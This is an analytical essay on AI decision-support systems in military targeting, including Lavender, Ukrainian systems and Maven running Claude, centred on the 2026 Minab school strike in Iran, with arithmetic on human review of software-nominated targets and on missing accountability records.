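The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, relying on a later report by Elizabeth Dwoskin of the Washington Post, write that the early accounts of reviews lasting only seconds were "likely incorrect". In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to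 accept.

More review time would help if analysts were careless, but not if commanders had set the probability required for a strike too low. If commanders accept a 70% probability that a man is a militant, a diligent analyst can spend an hour on the file, confirm that the estimate is 70% and approve the strike. Even if everybody followed the rules, as many as three in ten men with that estimate would be wrong targets.

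Kahn and colleagues make the correction in a footnote and say that the controversy is outside the scope of their article, so the footnote can't settle the matter. Practice may also have varied between units. Abraham's sources give reason to believe that some reviews were very short, but they can't provide an average, and the Israeli military hasn't published records needed to calculate one.

### Ukraine

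Ukraine uses AI decision support across a long front and against an enemy that jams signals and hides its vehicles. Kahn and colleagues name three systems, Delta, GisArta and Kropyva, which combine battlefield data and give recommendations. The systems let a drone crew's sighting reach an artillery unit quickly. Ukraine's use of them is good evidence that armies find such software useful, but a system can be heavily used without being accurate.

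Automatic targeting has had more modest results. A representative of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center told Air Force Times that the technology captures fewer than half of targets because the rest are still camouflaged. This is one company's estimate, not a figure for the whole army, but it fits the earlier calculation about decoys.

### Maven and Claude in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Sources familiar with the operations told Lyngaas that Anthropic's Claude sifted data to flag potential targets. War on the Rocks describes Maven, running Claude, as helping to generate and prioritise targets. AI's role in both finding and ranking targets is therefore fairly well established, although most of the details come from anonymous sources.

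Retired General Michael Kurilla, who commanded US forces in the Middle East, said in April that his command had built a system able to strike more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours. He recalled that in Afghanistan the military's ability to gather and analyse data had limited the pace. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven had replaced a process in which people moved detections by hand between eight or nine separate systems.

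The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. That figure is close to the number struck, but commanders may not have struck everything Claude suggested. Planners had listed some Iranian sites years before, so software may have raised their priority rather than discovered them. Nobody has published how many of the first day's targets came from planners and how many from software, or how many recommendations people rejected.

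### The strike on the school in Minab

That day, two American Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that small failures had accumulated. Bloomberg's account appears in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

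The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Commercial satellite images show that walls and new entrances separated it from the base by about 2017. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. In 2019 an American analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to classify the site as a military facility.

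Staff loaded this record into Maven with many others, and Minab became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. The administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, which left less time to finalise targets. Some personnel at US Central Command, which conducted the strike, expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials thought these people relied too much on its AI.

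It isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The integrators whom Müller and colleagues describe have the job of preventing this kind of misunderstanding. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work said the function had already caught some anomalies.

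In July, three sources gave CNN a different account. They said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Both accounts could be true if different people used different software, or if staff dismissed some alerts and took the absence of others as reassurance. The difference affects the remedy, because an extra alert would help people who wrongly thought they already had one but would do little for people who were ignoring the alerts they had.

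Reports about the satellite images also conflict. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* describes a New York Times report that targeting officials relied on images about seven years old, which did not show the school. Images that old would date from about early 2019 and should have shown the walls and play markings that were visible in 2018. Either the officials used older images than reported, or the school was visible and nobody recognised it.

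Public accounts of AI's role in the strike changed over the year. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* reported that a preliminary inquiry had found that Central Command used coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. In May, Lyngaas wrote that it was still unclear whether AI had contributed to the error. By September, officials counted overreliance on AI among the causes.

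These accounts are compatible, because relying too much on a machine is a human error. At most, they support the claims that the military's own database contained a false classification, that Maven's recommendations included the site, and that some staff expected the software to catch a problem it missed. They don't establish that Maven or Claude misidentified the school, and nobody has shown publicly what Claude did with the Minab record, if anything.

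A similar mistake happened without modern AI. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because planners had the wrong location for a Yugoslav military supply agency and their databases still listed the embassy at an old address. An intelligence officer doubted the target and told colleagues, but the strike went ahead. At Minab, Maven may have made such a mistake harder to catch by leaving less time for anyone to ask questions.

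The law applies to these decisions whether or not software helped to make them. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September, United Nations investigators found that the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence", and that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. They reached the same view of a strike in Lamerd that killed 22 people, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Their report isn't binding, but courts could use it as evidence.

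### Who was checking for civilian harm

In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after analysts misidentified them, and the Biden administration then built up teams to reduce civilian harm. These teams map the civilian surroundings of a target, estimate who is likely to be there and suggest less dangerous ways to strike. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later cut several of the teams by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people in total. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one.

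No member of that team reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory. The officials blame both the cuts and a separate decision to leave the team out of planning and operations. They could not say whether a review would have saved the school, and it might not have if the reviewers had consulted only the same false record. They would have had a better chance of saving it with a map that showed the separate entrance and the football pitch.

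In May 2026 the Defense Department's inspector general reviewed the department's civilian-harm work, which Oliverio covers in an article on a congressional hearing. An audit can establish whether offices have enough staff and follow their procedures, but a different kind of test is needed to show whether they would catch an error. For example, an exercise could include a disused base that is now a school, to see whether anyone notices.

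The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives, held the hearing on 16 September. In its notice for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the commission said it would examine the technology's human rights and humanitarian implications. The witnesses' warning that human approval may not ensure control is consistent with what officials later said about Minab. But the warning is expert testimony and doesn't show how often hurried reviewers approve a wrong target.

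A week later, Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials with the related concern that the department had put adopting AI ahead of governing it effectively, and that this may have led to faulty operations (Briseño, 2026, *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*).

### The arithmetic of review

The work of checking targets nominated by software can grow quickly. In an invented example, software nominates 1,000 targets in a day and 90% of them are correct, so the list contains 100 errors. If reviewers catch 30% of the errors, 70 remain. At 20 minutes per review, checking the whole list takes 333 hours.

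Finishing that work in a day would take 14 reviewers working without rest, or about 42 each working an eight-hour shift. At the 20 seconds that Abraham's sources described, one reviewer could finish in under six hours, but would have time to read little more than a label. In either case, an armed force could claim that a human approved every target.

Reviewers also reject some correct nominations. If they reject 5% of the 900 correct ones, they lose 45 valid targets and approve 925 nominations in total, 70 of which are wrong. The review has therefore reduced the share of errors from 10% to 7.6%. A commander must decide whether this is worth 333 hours of work and 45 lost targets, and it may well be if one of the errors it catches is a school.

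A force could use its reviewers' time better. Suppose 200 of the nominations rely on images more than two years old, and these include 80 of the 100 errors. Reviewers skip the other 800 and spend an hour on each of the 200, comparing it with a new image. If they catch 70% of the errors in that group, 24 remain there and 20 among the rest, for a total of 44. This is fewer errors than before, and the review takes 200 hours, 133 fewer than before.

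This plan depends on knowing which files are old and having a new image to compare them with. Twice as many reviewers looking at the same outdated record would mostly confirm it. Correcting the data first can help even more. If 97% of the nominations were correct, 30 would be wrong, and reviewers who still caught 30% of those errors would miss 21.

### Whether speed or data matters more

Critics of rapid targeting argue that speed can make human approval a formality, because a person may have the authority to reject a strike but no time to find a reason to. In laboratory experiments, people sometimes accept wrong advice even without a queue of targets or a superior demanding results. Minab gives the critics' argument some support, because the officials directly blamed the compressed schedule. With another day to work on the list, staff might have found the analyst's note or looked at a commercial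 satellite image.

Supporters of AI reply that time alone doesn't guarantee care. Analysts in Kabul watched a car for hours and still took an aid worker for a bomber. Software could search every connected database for a conflicting note and compare new images with old ones, and it could do this for 1,000 sites without getting tired. The missing note about Minab was well suited to this kind of check, since somebody had already done the hard part of noticing the change. War on the Rocks suggests using AI as a permanent "red team" to look for legal, ethical and strategic reasons to reject each recommendation.

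The two arguments can both be right, because an armed force can use the time that software saves to check each target more thoroughly or to strike more targets. The published evidence suggests that the United States mainly used it to strike more targets at the start of the Iran war. It shortened the preparation of target lists from hours to minutes and reduced the staff who looked for civilian harm. Palantir built its tool for re-examining intelligence only after the school was destroyed.

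A more accurate targeting process can still cause more harm if it produces more targets. Suppose an older process produces 50 targets a day, of which 5% are wrong, and a newer one produces 1,000 a day, of which 2% are wrong. The error rate has fallen by more than half, but if every target is struck, wrongful strikes have risen eightfold, from an average of 2.5 a day to 20. Whether the extra strikes are worth the extra errors depends on what they achieve, including whether they shorten the war.

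The case for better data is convincing about what software could do. The critics have better evidence about what happened at Minab, though it covers only one strike and comes from anonymous officials. Neither side can yet show the overall effect of AI on civilian harm.

### What the missing records hide

To measure that effect, researchers would need to know how many nominations the software made, how many were wrong, how many of those errors people caught and how many correct nominations they rejected. They would also need the same figures for comparable targets that staffs chose without AI. No armed force in these wars has published all of these figures. The number of targets struck in a day measures output, and the number of known civilian deaths omits wrong strikes that killed nobody or that nobody investigated.

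An accurate hit rate wouldn't show whether the right targets were chosen, because a missile can strike exactly the coordinates it received and still destroy a school. For each strike in a sample, investigators would have to establish what the building was, what the staff believed it was, and whether the evidence available at the time should have changed their minds. The sample would also have to include strikes that nobody had complained about, since an inquiry into known disasters can't estimate how common the same mistakes are.

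The military already has some of the procedures for this. After a strike, it carries out a "battle damage assessment" in three stages. The first two were complete within a week and established that the United States had hit the Minab school. In the third, analysts review all the relevant images and intelligence. Leaders held off ordering that stage for months, according to Cohen.

The investigation began in March and was nearly complete for several months, but the Pentagon had not released its report by October. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials planned to hold it until after the elections. A Pentagon official said that the investigation was continuing. It is reasonable to withhold technical details, because an enemy who learned which errors a targeting system makes could build decoys to exploit them. That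 risk is a weaker reason to withhold how many strikes the military reviewed and how many it judged to be mistakes.

A bill from the House Armed Services Committee would require the Pentagon to give the committee its final Minab report within 30 days of completion. The Senate's draft would also cover other investigations of civilian harm. The Minab report could show whether staff ignored an alert or expected one that didn't exist. But it would describe only one of more than 1,000 targets on the first day, and the public doesn't know how many of the others were wrong.
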